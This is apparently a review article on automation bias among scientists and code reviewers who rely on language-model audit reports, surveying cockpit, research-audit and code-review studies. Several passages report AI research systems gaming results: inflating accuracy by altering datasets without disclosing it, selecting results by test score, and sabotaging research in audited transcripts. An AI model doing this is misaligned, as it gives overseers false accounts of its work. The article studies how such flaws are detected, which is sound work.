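# Automation bias in human reviewers who rely on language-model audit reports

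## Automation bias and what an audit report gives a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output more than its reliability warrants, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in studies of aircraft cockpits, where computers had begun to report faults and recommend actions that pilots had previously worked out from their instruments. Researchers later looked for it in radiology, legal work and software development.

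A newer setting is scientific research that AI systems carry out. Some handle a whole project, proposing a hypothesis, writing and running the code, and drafting the paper. The scientist in charge has seen little of that work, so a second language model often reads the code, logs, data or text and writes an audit report describing the problems it finds. The scientist reads the report and decides what to believe about the research.

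An audit report may point to a mistake that nobody would have found by hand. It may also contain a false alarm that the scientist accepts, or omit a serious mistake in a file that the scientist never opens because the report was reassuring. Only one small study has tested scientists in exactly this situation, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of work.

### Why auditors read code and logs

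Journals and conferences have long judged research mainly by the manuscript. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested whether the manuscript is enough to judge research done by an AI system. They ran two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task they invented so that it could not have been in either system's training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule sorted the rows into "accept" and "reject".

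In one experiment, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels in data they had built, so the best honest accuracy was about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of its twenty runs, according to the run records in an earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). It got these scores by cutting down the dataset or generating a new one, not by looking at the test answers, and the finished paper did not always mention the change. When it didn't, someone reading only the paper would have seen an excellent score and no reason to doubt it.

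Another experiment tested how the systems choose which of their own results to develop and report. The researchers gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects, ranked by their results on training and validation data (the data used to build and tune a model). When the scores on the final test data agreed with that ranking, the system picked the top candidate 82% of the time and never picked the bottom one. The researchers then reversed the test scores without changing anything else, and the system picked the bottom candidate 49% of the time. Selecting by test score inflates the published result, much like running many analyses and reporting the one that worked. The discarded candidates appear in the logs but not in the paper.

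Luo and colleagues then built an auditor by giving a language model the task description, the paper and a set of rules for spotting one particular flaw. It answered yes or no with an explanation. They tested it with and without the execution logs and generated code. Half of the test projects contained the flaw, so guessing would score about 50%. Adding the logs and code raised the auditor's accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed flaws and false alarms, rose from 0.42 to 0.81.

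The earlier version of the study covered four flaws where the published one has five, and its overall accuracy was lower (51.4% and 74.0%). It does separate the flaws that the auditor caught from the sound projects that it wrongly flagged:

| Flaw | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
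| Test data leaking into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The case for having the auditor read the whole record is strong, but a reader of its report would still have many errors to sort out. Even with the full record, the auditor missed a third of the projects that had selected results by test score and raised a false alarm on more than a quarter of the sound ones. The test conditions were also fairly favourable. Leakage and metric misuse rarely occurred on their own, so the researchers planted them by altering code and logs. The auditor had a rule for each flaw it was looking for and no instructions to look for others. The researchers describe it as a "rule-guided forensic prompting framework" and warn against treating it as a general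 scientific auditor.

In practice, the logs are too long for human reviewers to read themselves. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a research system of that name, describes tens of thousands of lines of generated code in a project, and millions of lines once the logs are included. A scientist needs an audit report because the record is so long, but that length also makes the report hard to check.

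### What the report contains and what it leaves open

Audit reports have no standard form, but those from the CrossAudit system are a fair example. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes and tests this system, in which one model writes code or results and a model from a different vendor reads them. The second model returns a list of findings and grades each as a blocker or as advisory. A finding like this, which points to a specific problem, is called a flag.

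Before the model reads anything, ordinary programs run fixed checks on the same files. One checks whether every number in a write-up matches the source file and passage cited for it. CrossAudit labels the programs' findings "verified", because anyone can rerun the checks and get the same answer, and labels the model's findings "raised". A fixed rule then computes a verdict. A failed programmed check always blocks the work. A blocker based only on the model's reading either blocks the work or goes to a person, depending on the project's settings. Work that passes gets a receipt recording the exact versions of the files and rulebook that the auditor received.

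Other systems let the scientist ask questions. Queen and colleagues use the term audit agent for a language model with tools that inspects a saved research record on request. A scientist can ask it why the system ran an analysis or which evidence lies behind a claim, and can have it rerun a result or start a follow-up from an earlier point in the project. Their audit agents exposed a case in which the research system had used test data while developing a model, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the affected work. (They also ran a small trial of researchers with and without such an agent.)

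The unflagged part of the work is everything the report raises no problem with. It is usually by far the larger part, and in a clean report, one with no serious findings, it is nearly everything. A receipt proves which files went into the auditor, but not how well the model examined each one. A list of findings looks the same whether the remaining files are sound or the model overlooked their faults.

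The reviewer still has to judge whether each flag is correct and whether the problem, if real, changes the conclusion. Dong's tests on scientific code show that an auditor can flag many correct programs. CrossAudit's auditor read programs for single steps of larger research problems, eight times each, and flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. Some of its objections to correct programs were that one step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task description to focus on the single step and tested the same programs again, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. A reviewer who saw only the report could not have told how much of it came from the wording of the task.

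The reviewer must also decide where else to look and when to stop. Automation bias can affect any of these decisions. Accepting something wrong because the aid said it is called a commission error, as when a scientist discards a valid result because of a mistaken flag. Missing a problem because the aid did not point to it is called an omission error, as when a scientist skips an unflagged file that contains a bug. Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first findings people see influence where they look and what they conclude. Three flags about statistics at the top of a report may lead a reviewer to check every statistical test in the project but not the code that loaded the data. Anchoring can therefore cause omission errors even in a reviewer who works hard and distrusts the auditor.

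### The flight-simulation experiments

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment that established the first two errors. Skitka describes its design in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, each a little over eight minutes long. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events.

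All the students had the map and the gauges, and half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. The aid gave no alert for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) quoted the team's answer to whether such aids lower vigilance: "Put simply, the answer is yes." The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. This commission result is weaker evidence than the omission result, which compares two groups on the same events. It has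 no control group because students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

The aided students underestimated the aid but still followed its wrong instructions. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they rated its instructions as less accurate than they were. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). These correlations are only weak evidence about the cause, because the analysis covered 39 people and the questionnaire came after the flights.

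In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce the two errors with another 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction made a difference to either error. An order to verify every instruction did not measurably help. Teaching students about the two errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 of six under normal training to 2.59, but it did not change the number of events they missed.

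Pilots made the same errors as the students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights that allowed both kinds of error. Their paper, *Automation Bias*, describes the bias as a mental shortcut in which people act on the computer's cue without searching carefully themselves. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, reported by Aviation Today, the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

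A reviewer who follows a wrong flag may never have opened the file that refutes it, or may have opened it and given it too little weight. Skitka treated these as competing explanations of commission errors. The most influential general account emphasises attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency (poor monitoring of an automated system), which researchers had mostly studied separately until then. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They then check the automated task less often because it seems to need less attention. On this account, automation bias and complacency have much the same source, and both occur in experts as well as novices.

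The flight simulator study only partly fits the account. The joystick task was continuous, but the aided students tracked the target no better than the others, so whatever attention they withdrew from the gauges did not improve their flying. For scientists, the account suggests that omission errors should grow with workload, and a reviewer with a long project record and a deadline has a heavy workload. But this inference comes from cockpit tasks and may not carry over to audits, where reviewers have no continuous second task and can stop and think for as long as the schedule allows.

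### When relying on the aid is reasonable

Although the aid in Skitka's first experiment made errors, students who had it responded correctly to more of the 100 events on average, 88.67 against 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the gap was wider, 83.03 against 71.85.

Relying on an aid that is usually right is therefore not a bias in itself. The students' errors count as bias because they had a better source on the same screen and knew it was always accurate. A scientist reading an audit report rarely has such a source. Checking a single flag may take an afternoon, and the logs may not show whether it is right. If an auditor's flags are right nineteen times out of twenty and the point is minor, accepting a flag unchecked can be good judgement, even when the flag turns out to be wrong. A count of wrong flags that reviewers accepted is thus weak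 evidence of bias unless we also know how reliable the auditor was and how much work a check would have taken.

Flags and the absence of flags also deserve separate degrees of trust, which can differ widely. Dong tested the CrossAudit program that traces reported numbers to their sources. It flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the underlying files, and it flagged no sound report. But it passed all 25 reports in which the same wrong result appeared in the write-up, the results file and the log. The language model flagged 23 of those 25. A reviewer could accept every flag from this program without checking it, but would be badly mistaken to treat a pass as evidence that the result was true. How likely errors are to remain after a clean report also depends on how common they were to begin with.

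### Combined coverage

To compare cases as different as radiology and code review, it helps to have one measure of how an auditor and a human do together. Suppose a piece of research contains a known set of errors, for instance because experimenters planted them. The auditor finds a share *a* of the errors; this share is its recall. Of the errors that the auditor missed, the human finds a share *h*. Combined coverage, the share that the auditor, the human or both find, is then

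*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

An auditor with *a* = 0.6 finds 60 of 100 errors and leaves 40. A reviewer who finds half of those 40 brings the total to 80, a coverage of 0.80. If the same reviewer reads the report, concentrates on the flags and finds only a tenth of the 40, the total is 64 and coverage is 0.64. The auditor found the same 60 errors both times, so the 16 fewer errors found are due to the reviewer searching less.

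Whether the reviewer would have done better without the report depends on the auditor. A reviewer who finds half of all errors alone still gains from this auditor's report, because coverage rises from 0.50 to 0.64. With a weaker auditor, at *a* = 0.3, the same drop to *h* = 0.1 gives a coverage of 0.37, which is worse than working alone. If *r* is the reviewer's recall when working alone, the break-even point is *h* = (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or about 0.29 for *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.3. Assistance can also fail to help in practice. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams assessed whether published social science could be reproduced, and those with AI assistance did no better than those without it.

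The formula treats an error as found once the auditor flags it, although a reviewer may wrongly dismiss a correct flag. It also ignores false flags, which often increase as *a* rises. On general-purpose code with faults that visible tests had missed, Dong's auditor caught 10.7% of defective programs in one reading and 30.0% over eight, but by the eighth reading it had also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

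*h* is harder to measure. Researchers often know how well people do alone, but they can use that figure in place of *h* to estimate what a person and an auditor could achieve together only if the two miss errors independently, so that the errors the auditor misses are no harder for the human than the rest. Two automated checkers came close to independence in one of Dong's experiments. Out of 140 faulty data items, a program built from the datasets' documentation flagged 92 and the language model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, and independence would predict about 114.

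Human reviewers and language models may well find more of the same errors than they would if their detections were independent, because some mistakes are easy for anyone to spot. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 70% of the errors that an auditor with *a* = 0.6 also finds, but only 20% of the errors that the auditor misses. The reviewer's unaided recall is 0.50, which under independence would give a combined coverage of 0.80. But *h* is only 0.2, so coverage is 0.68, even without automation bias. A low *h* alone therefore doesn't show that the report affected the reviewer. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison group that faces the same missed errors without a report. The flight-simulation experiment had such a group, and on the six events that the aid failed to announce, *h* was 0.97 for students without the aid and 0.59 for students with it.

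## Eight researchers checking an AI-written paper with and without an audit agent

The DiscoveryAgent paper includes a small trial of an audit agent. Queen and colleagues used AI agents to write up a project that DiscoveryAgent had carried out, planted 36 errors in the resulting paper, and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find what was wrong with it. Four worked from the paper and the code. The other four could also question an audit agent with access to the full record of the project. Reviewers with the agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for those without it.

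The trial measured how many errors an audit agent helps people find, which bears on automation bias only indirectly.

### The research record and the agent that searches it

The project used ProteinGym, a public collection of laboratory measurements, to predict how changes to a protein's sequence alter its function. DiscoveryAgent works in rounds and tests one hypothesis in each. A language model called the director sends one request at a time to other agents. These agents search the literature or write and run code, and each returns a short report.

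After every request, the system saves a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the running report, both as a data file and in a human-readable form. A version-control system keeps the history of the code, data and figures, and labels each change with the round and request that produced it. Someone who doubts a sentence in the paper can therefore, given enough time, trace it back to the step where the result first appeared.

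The audit agent is a language model that does this tracing on request. Participants had a read-only version, which could open and search files and run shell commands but could not edit anything or fetch web pages. It could compare a statement in the paper with the record, but it could not repeat an experiment to check whether the record was right. Queen and colleagues used the version that can rerun results for their own follow-up work.

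### How the researchers planted the errors

The paper covered the first five rounds of the protein project. Queen and colleagues prompted language models to suggest 25 alterations that would misrepresent the work and grade each one as easy, medium or hard to find. They did this three times, producing 75 candidates.

They first removed the changes that were easy to find, most of which were large and obvious. Then they went through the rest by hand and removed duplicates and changes that reviewers had almost no chance of finding in the time available, such as a small change to a number that stayed within its error bars. A language model wrote the remaining 36 changes into the paper.

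Each planted error was a statement in the paper's text that the code, the logs or both contradicted. The code and logs were not changed. Errors like these suit a tool that can search a large record quickly. The trial tested whether reviewers noticed a paper misdescribing the research, so it provides little evidence about whether they would notice unsound research that the paper described accurately. Audit agents may be weaker at catching such research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a case in which agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

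Queen and colleagues randomly assigned the eight participants to the two groups and gave everyone the same altered paper and the same code. They asked for the kind of comments a conference reviewer would make, with a short summary, a location and an explanation for each problem. Participants timed the hour themselves.

A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then compared each finding with the list of 36 errors. It was not told who had written the finding or which group the writer was in. A finding counted as a match only if it identified the specific claim that had changed. The model scored each finding five times and gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54. The researchers settled two findings by hand, including one whose five scores matched each other but not an earlier scoring.

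### What the reviewers found

| | Paper and code only | Audit agent and checkpoints as well |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Distinct planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |
| Findings per person that matched no planted error | 5.00 | 4.75 |

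The abstract of the DiscoveryAgent paper reports that reviewers with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those without it. That ratio depends on a single discovery, because the four unaided reviewers averaged 0.25 errors, which means that one of them found one planted error and the other three found none. If one of those three had also found one, the ratio would have been 7.

The gap of about three errors per person is a better summary, although four people per group are too few to estimate its size precisely. Even if every assisted reviewer outscored every unaided one, chance alone would produce that result about once in 70 such trials, because there are 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

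Each assisted reviewer still missed about 90% of the planted errors. Their individual counts of errors found add up to 14, so even if no two of them found the same error, the four together missed at least 22 of the 36.

A reviewer with one hour to check a paper containing 36 errors will miss most of them, even if they stay alert throughout and trust nothing, so the 90% should not be read as a measure of automation bias. The assisted reviewers wrote down a finding about every seven minutes, if they used the whole hour. Even if each finding had matched a different planted error, they would have found only 23% of the total.

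The unaided score is also unusually low. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises three trials in which experimenters put errors into manuscripts and sent them to journal reviewers. In the first, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight errors. In the second, 203 found about a third of ten major errors, and in the third, 522 found 2.6 of nine. The journal reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, while the unaided group in the DiscoveryAgent trial caught less than 1%. This is probably because the journal reviewers could spot many of the errors by reading the manuscript carefully. In the DiscoveryAgent trial, a reviewer often had to find the right place in a large codebase, and the experimenters had already removed the easy errors.

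### Differences between the two groups

Queen and colleagues barred the reviewers who worked without the audit agent from using any AI tools, including chat assistants, coding agents and editors with AI features, and allowed them only ordinary search tools. Few machine-learning researchers would inspect an unfamiliar codebase without AI in 2026. Because the trial compares an audit agent with no AI, it cannot show how much better a purpose-built audit agent is than the coding assistant a reviewer would otherwise use.

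The assisted group also had the checkpoints. Some planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, in which case the unaided reviewers had nothing to check them against. A third group with the checkpoints but no AI could have separated the value of the extra records from that of the agent. The records are so long that this group might not have gained much, but nobody has tested it.

### The automated test on 50 claims

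Queen and colleagues also tested auditors without any human reviewers. The project this time was a classifier for variable stars. They extracted 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report and altered 25 of them, repeating this five times with a different random selection. Some alterations changed a number or a sample size. Others inflated an effect, removed a stated limitation or claimed a validation step that the record did not contain.

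The auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, received the claims and the project record and had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. Its F1 score was 0.965, but fell to 0.268 when it had the report without the record. An auditor that labelled all 50 claims as misrepresented would have scored 0.67, because it would have caught every altered claim and been right half the time. The score of 0.268 therefore suggests that the model seldom chose that label without the record.

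The record also has to be easy to search. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on reports from two other research systems, and the auditors did worse. One report gave data coverage as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Three of six auditors missed this, because the obvious summary file only pointed to another file that contained the true value. Another report left out a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, although the evidence was in the record, scattered across separate experiments.

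An F1 score of 0.965 implies that the auditor caught at least 93% of the altered claims. The gap between this and the 10% that assisted reviewers found doesn't show that the humans wasted most of the agent's ability, because the two tasks were too different. In the automated test, the auditor received a report already divided into 50 statements and had to give a verdict on each, so it could not overlook any. The human reviewers had a continuous paper with an unknown number of errors. Within an hour, they had to decide which sentences to doubt, question the agent, judge its answers and write up the results.

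The human trial also used a different project, left out the easy errors, and scored reviewers by how many planted errors they found. Unlike the F1 score used for auditors, this count does not fall when a reviewer raises false alarms.

### No result for the auditor alone

A fair comparison would give the auditor the same paper with the 36 errors, ask it to review the whole text, and score its findings the way the researchers scored the participants'. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a paper on another system that writes and checks papers, describes a roughly similar test. The system's developers planted errors in a finished paper, reran only the auditing stage, three times, and counted an error as found when an auditor flagged the sentence that contained it.

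Without a test of the agent working alone, we cannot split combined coverage in the DiscoveryAgent trial into what the auditor finds and what the human finds among the rest. If the agent could have listed 20 of the 36 errors by itself, the assisted reviewers used only a small part of its ability, and a scientist with an hour to spare would do better to ask for the list. If it would have found only two, the reviewers' own questions and judgement produced much of the gain, and a finished report from the same model would have been far less useful than the conversation.

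Some evidence suggests that people can perform worse than the models assisting them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors with AI assistance examined research records, some of which contained deliberate sabotage. They had 90 minutes, the full records and the ability to run experiments. They struggled to tell sabotaged work from honest work and failed to identify most of the ways the work had been sabotaged. The best models, working alone and unable to run experiments, probably identified the sabotage better than the average human auditor did. Deliberate sabotage may be harder to find than the misstatements in the DiscoveryAgent trial, but the comparison shows why it matters how well the audit agent performs alone.

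Brodeur and colleagues found nearly the reverse with older models. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team spent up to seven hours checking published social science papers that contained coding errors known to the organisers. Some teams worked without AI, and some used ChatGPT as they liked. In the "AI-led" teams, people had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves. This comes close to testing the model alone, although people still wrote the prompts.

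Teams without AI found an average of 1.70 major errors (those that could affect the results under test), compared with 0.74 for teams assisted by ChatGPT and 0.23 for AI-led teams. Competent teams given a weak checker thus found fewer major errors than teams without one, even though they were free to ignore it. The assisted teams found slightly more minor errors than the teams without AI (1.40 against 1.00), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

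Automation bias and time spent on prompting could each explain the drop in major errors found, and the data do not clearly favour either. If relying on ChatGPT had caused the misses, the heaviest users should have found the fewest errors. Instead, the assisted teams that used it less found fewer errors, though these differences were not statistically significant. Overall, the teams missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about, and the assisted teams did not clearly miss a larger share than the others.

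The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, with nothing like DiscoveryAgent's searchable record. The unaided teams also had several hours and found real errors by hand, whereas the unaided reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent trial found almost nothing. An aid can improve results much more when people find almost nothing on their own, and it is much less likely to do measurable harm.

### Findings that matched no planted error

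Nineteen of the assisted group's 33 findings and 20 of the unaided group's 21 matched none of the planted errors. The scoring did not determine whether these findings were correct. Some may have been false alarms, and others may have been real faults that DiscoveryAgent or the agents that wrote the paper had introduced on their own.

Real faults are plausible because AI-written papers contain many errors that nobody planted. In *YouRA* (2026), a paper on another research system, people checked 270 problems that an automated tool had flagged in papers by three such systems, and confirmed 203 of them (75%). The rate was 90% for descriptions of methods that the system had made up, but only 52% for citations to works that supposedly did not exist. Human judgement is also imperfect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a comparison of 340 statistical claims in which an agent's audit and a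 human audit agreed on 86%, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes in both audits.

Any commission errors would appear among these unmatched findings. If the audit agent raised a false alarm and a participant copied it into the review, it would be among the 19, indistinguishable from a real fault that wasn't on the planted list. An expert could measure how often each group was wrong by checking all 39 unmatched findings against the record.

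Assisted reviewers reported 4.75 unmatched findings each and unaided reviewers 5.00, so the agent did not increase the number of claims of uncertain quality. This is mildly reassuring about commission errors but doesn't rule them out, because assisted reviewers might have replaced their own doubts with an equal number of mistaken ones from the agent.

### Questioning an agent and reading a finished report

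In one session, the audit agent flagged a statistical inconsistency in the paper. The participant disputed this, citing evidence in a figure that supported the paper. The agent then distinguished between the quantities being measured and withdrew its claim of a numerical error.

If the same flag had appeared in a finished report, the reader would have had to accept it or refute it without the auditor's help. Being able to argue with the auditor is an advantage, but it protected this participant only because they had looked at the figure and were prepared to disagree. A reviewer who trusted the first answer would have recorded a false error. A language model that withdraws a false flag when a reviewer objects may also withdraw a correct one, and the review would then miss a real problem. One session cannot show whether this would happen.

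Auditors outside the laboratory have had to retract findings too. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project that reproduced papers from the ICML conference. The project's organisers withdrew a claim that one paper's result was wrong after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

Questioning an agent also changes who decides where to look. In a finished report, the auditor has already chosen what to examine, and the reader sees its flags first. Reviewers who question an agent start from their own suspicions, so they should anchor less on the auditor's opening findings, although they may anchor on their own first idea instead. They can still miss a problem because nobody asked the right question, but they at least know which questions they asked, while readers of a finished report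 don't know which questions shaped it.

Questioning an audit agent and reading an audit report overlap, since a reviewer can ask the agent for a report. One participant did something similar by asking the agent to audit the paper's methods. The agent found that the numerical precision stated in the paper differed from that in the code, and it cited the code and the research records as evidence. The participant included the finding in the review. A reviewer who works this way for the whole hour is mostly reading reports, but can ask about them afterwards.

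Queen and colleagues did not measure whether assisted reviewers searched less in the parts of the paper the agent had not mentioned, or how confident the reviewers were at the end. Both measurements would have been useful, because an assisted reviewer who has found 3.5 errors and believes the rest of the paper is sound may be more likely to trust a flawed paper than an unaided reviewer who knows they have found nothing.

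*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 90 non-scientists, recruited online, judged statements from AI-generated data analyses, some of which contained planted errors. Participants tended to rate the statements as more accurate when they came with citations, which is a reason to look at reviewers' confidence. An audit agent is easier to check when it names the file and line behind each answer, but a reviewer who never opens the file may also trust the answer more because of the reference.

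Scientists do not always study an AI reviewer's output closely. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists analysing their own tissue images with Claude Science, an AI system with a built-in AI reviewer. Seven of them consulted the reviewer's checks, on 18 occasions in all. They glanced at the checks 13 times, looked closely four times, and once carried on without looking. Across all inspections in the study, only about half were glances.

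People might only glance at the reviewer's checks because they trust them too much or because they find them unimportant. The biologists' ratings suggest the second explanation. On a five-point scale for how much each source increased their trust, the reviewer's checks averaged 3.11, below the agent's explanations (3.90) and its code (3.62), though different numbers of people rated each. All ten biologists relied mainly on looking at the images, and all said that a full explanation and code would not be enough to make them trust a result they could not see. Hugie and colleagues did not measure whether the reviewer's checks helped anyone detect an error.

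Having an independent source did not always lead reviewers to the right conclusion. In one session, the AI agent had flagged unusually large cells. The biologist opened them in an image viewer, said "these are just big cells", and attributed their size to the type of tissue. In fact, they were large because the agent had outlined them with a method that did not suit that tissue.

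## Code reviewers who start from a machine-written review

Code review is the closest everyday equivalent of reading an audit report. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request. A colleague reads it, comments on any problems and decides whether to accept it. In many companies a language model now comments first, so the colleague starts with the model's list of problems and a larger amount of code that the model did not comment on.

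In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave developers a finished machine-written review and compared the results with reviews that developers wrote from scratch. Their study came closer to measuring whether reviewers search less in the parts that the machine did not mention, which the DiscoveryAgent trial did not measure.

### The experiment

Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 issues in 12 programs (six projects, each in Java and Python). Some were bugs, but most were weaknesses that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match the program. The researchers avoided issues that were very easy to spot, such as a bug that crashes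 the program.

Each developer agreed to write three reviews, one under each condition. In the first, they had no aid. In the second, they started from a review that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-sentence request. For the third, the researchers wrote a review covering every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers it was generated automatically. This condition imitates an auditor that finds every planted issue. Not everyone finished all three, so the analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same programs in each.

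The supplied comments appeared in the code editor, next to the lines they concerned. Developers could keep, reword or delete them, and add their own.

| | No aid | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | none supplied | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (average) | none supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
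| Share of planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews. (The averages in the table give 81%, presumably because the 89% gives short and long reviews equal weight.) That rate is high, but it does not measure commission errors, because the researchers did not plant false comments in GPT-4's reviews or report how many of its comments were wrong. The developers may have been right to keep most of them.

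### Where the reviewers commented

Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 distinct lines between them, 23% fewer than the 484 lines in the unaided reviews. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in every condition, so the total was lower because reviewers who started from GPT-4's reviews more often commented on the same lines. On one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues on lines that only one of them had marked, while three reviewers who started from GPT-4's review raised three such issues.

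Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the lines in the supplied review instead of searching elsewhere. The line counts only partly support this, because two reviewers who keep the same seven comments will overlap on those lines however carefully they search the rest of the code. Counting comments also misses code that a reviewer studied and found sound.

The number of issues reported suggests that developers kept looking after they were given a review. Those given GPT-4's review kept an average of 7.1 of its issues and added 4.7 of their own. Those given the complete review added 5.6, none of them planted, because that review already contained every planted issue. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues. If they found half of the four planted issues in an average program, about 5.7 of the issues they reported were not planted. By this rough estimate, developers given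 the complete review found about as many unplanted issues as unaided reviewers did.

Earlier experiments with human comments also had mixed results. Spadini and colleagues showed some of their 85 participants an existing review comment that pointed out a bug, to test whether it would make them look for similar bugs and miss other kinds. According to *First Come First Served* (2022), it did not. However, a reviewer given one comment still has much of the review to do, whereas GPT-4 supplied nearly nine comments per program, and each needed checking.

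*First Come First Served* reports an experiment with 106 participants on the order of files in a code review. Participants were more likely to find a bug in a file that came early. This suggests that even unaided reviewers search some parts of the code better than others. An audit report with no mistakes in its findings could therefore still affect what its reader finds through the order in which it lists files.

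A second reviewer is useful largely because they notice things the first reviewer missed. If two scientists start from the same audit report and comment on the same places, the second adds less than they would have without the report.

### How many of the remaining issues they found

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. The median reviewer who started from one ended with 50%, the same as the median unaided reviewer. The researchers also found almost no difference between the two conditions in the chance of finding an issue when they fitted a statistical model to all the planted issues, adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the reviewer's experience.

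The combined-coverage formula gives a rough estimate of how many issues the aided reviewers may have missed. Out of 100 planted issues, GPT-4's reviews would list 42. Unaided reviewers find half of all issues, so a reviewer who searched for the other 58 equally well would find 29 more, for a total of 71. The aided reviewers found about 50. If they kept all 42 correct flags, they found only about eight of the other 58, or 14%.

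This figure is rough because it combines a mean (42%) with a median (50%). The median is also imprecise, since each program contained between one and seven planted issues and scores therefore moved in large steps. If both groups actually averaged 60%, the aided reviewers would have found 31% of what GPT-4 missed, which is still only about half of what independent search would predict.

The reviewers may also have deleted some correct flags. If they deleted a tenth of them, they kept about 38 out of 100 and must have found the other 12 themselves, or 21% of what GPT-4 missed. This correction is probably too large, because reviewers with the complete review kept nearly every correct comment.

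A more serious objection is that the issues GPT-4 missed may also be hard for people. This would explain the whole shortfall only if unaided reviewers found every issue that GPT-4 found and just 14% of the rest. That is unlikely, but a weaker correlation is plausible. If unaided reviewers found 80% of the issues that GPT-4 found, they must have found about 28% of the others to reach 50% overall. An aided reviewer would then be expected to find 58% of all issues, not 71%.

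More recent evidence suggests a weaker link. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks from the history of open-source projects. Each task contains a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the project accepted the change, and in the other half, someone found it only later.

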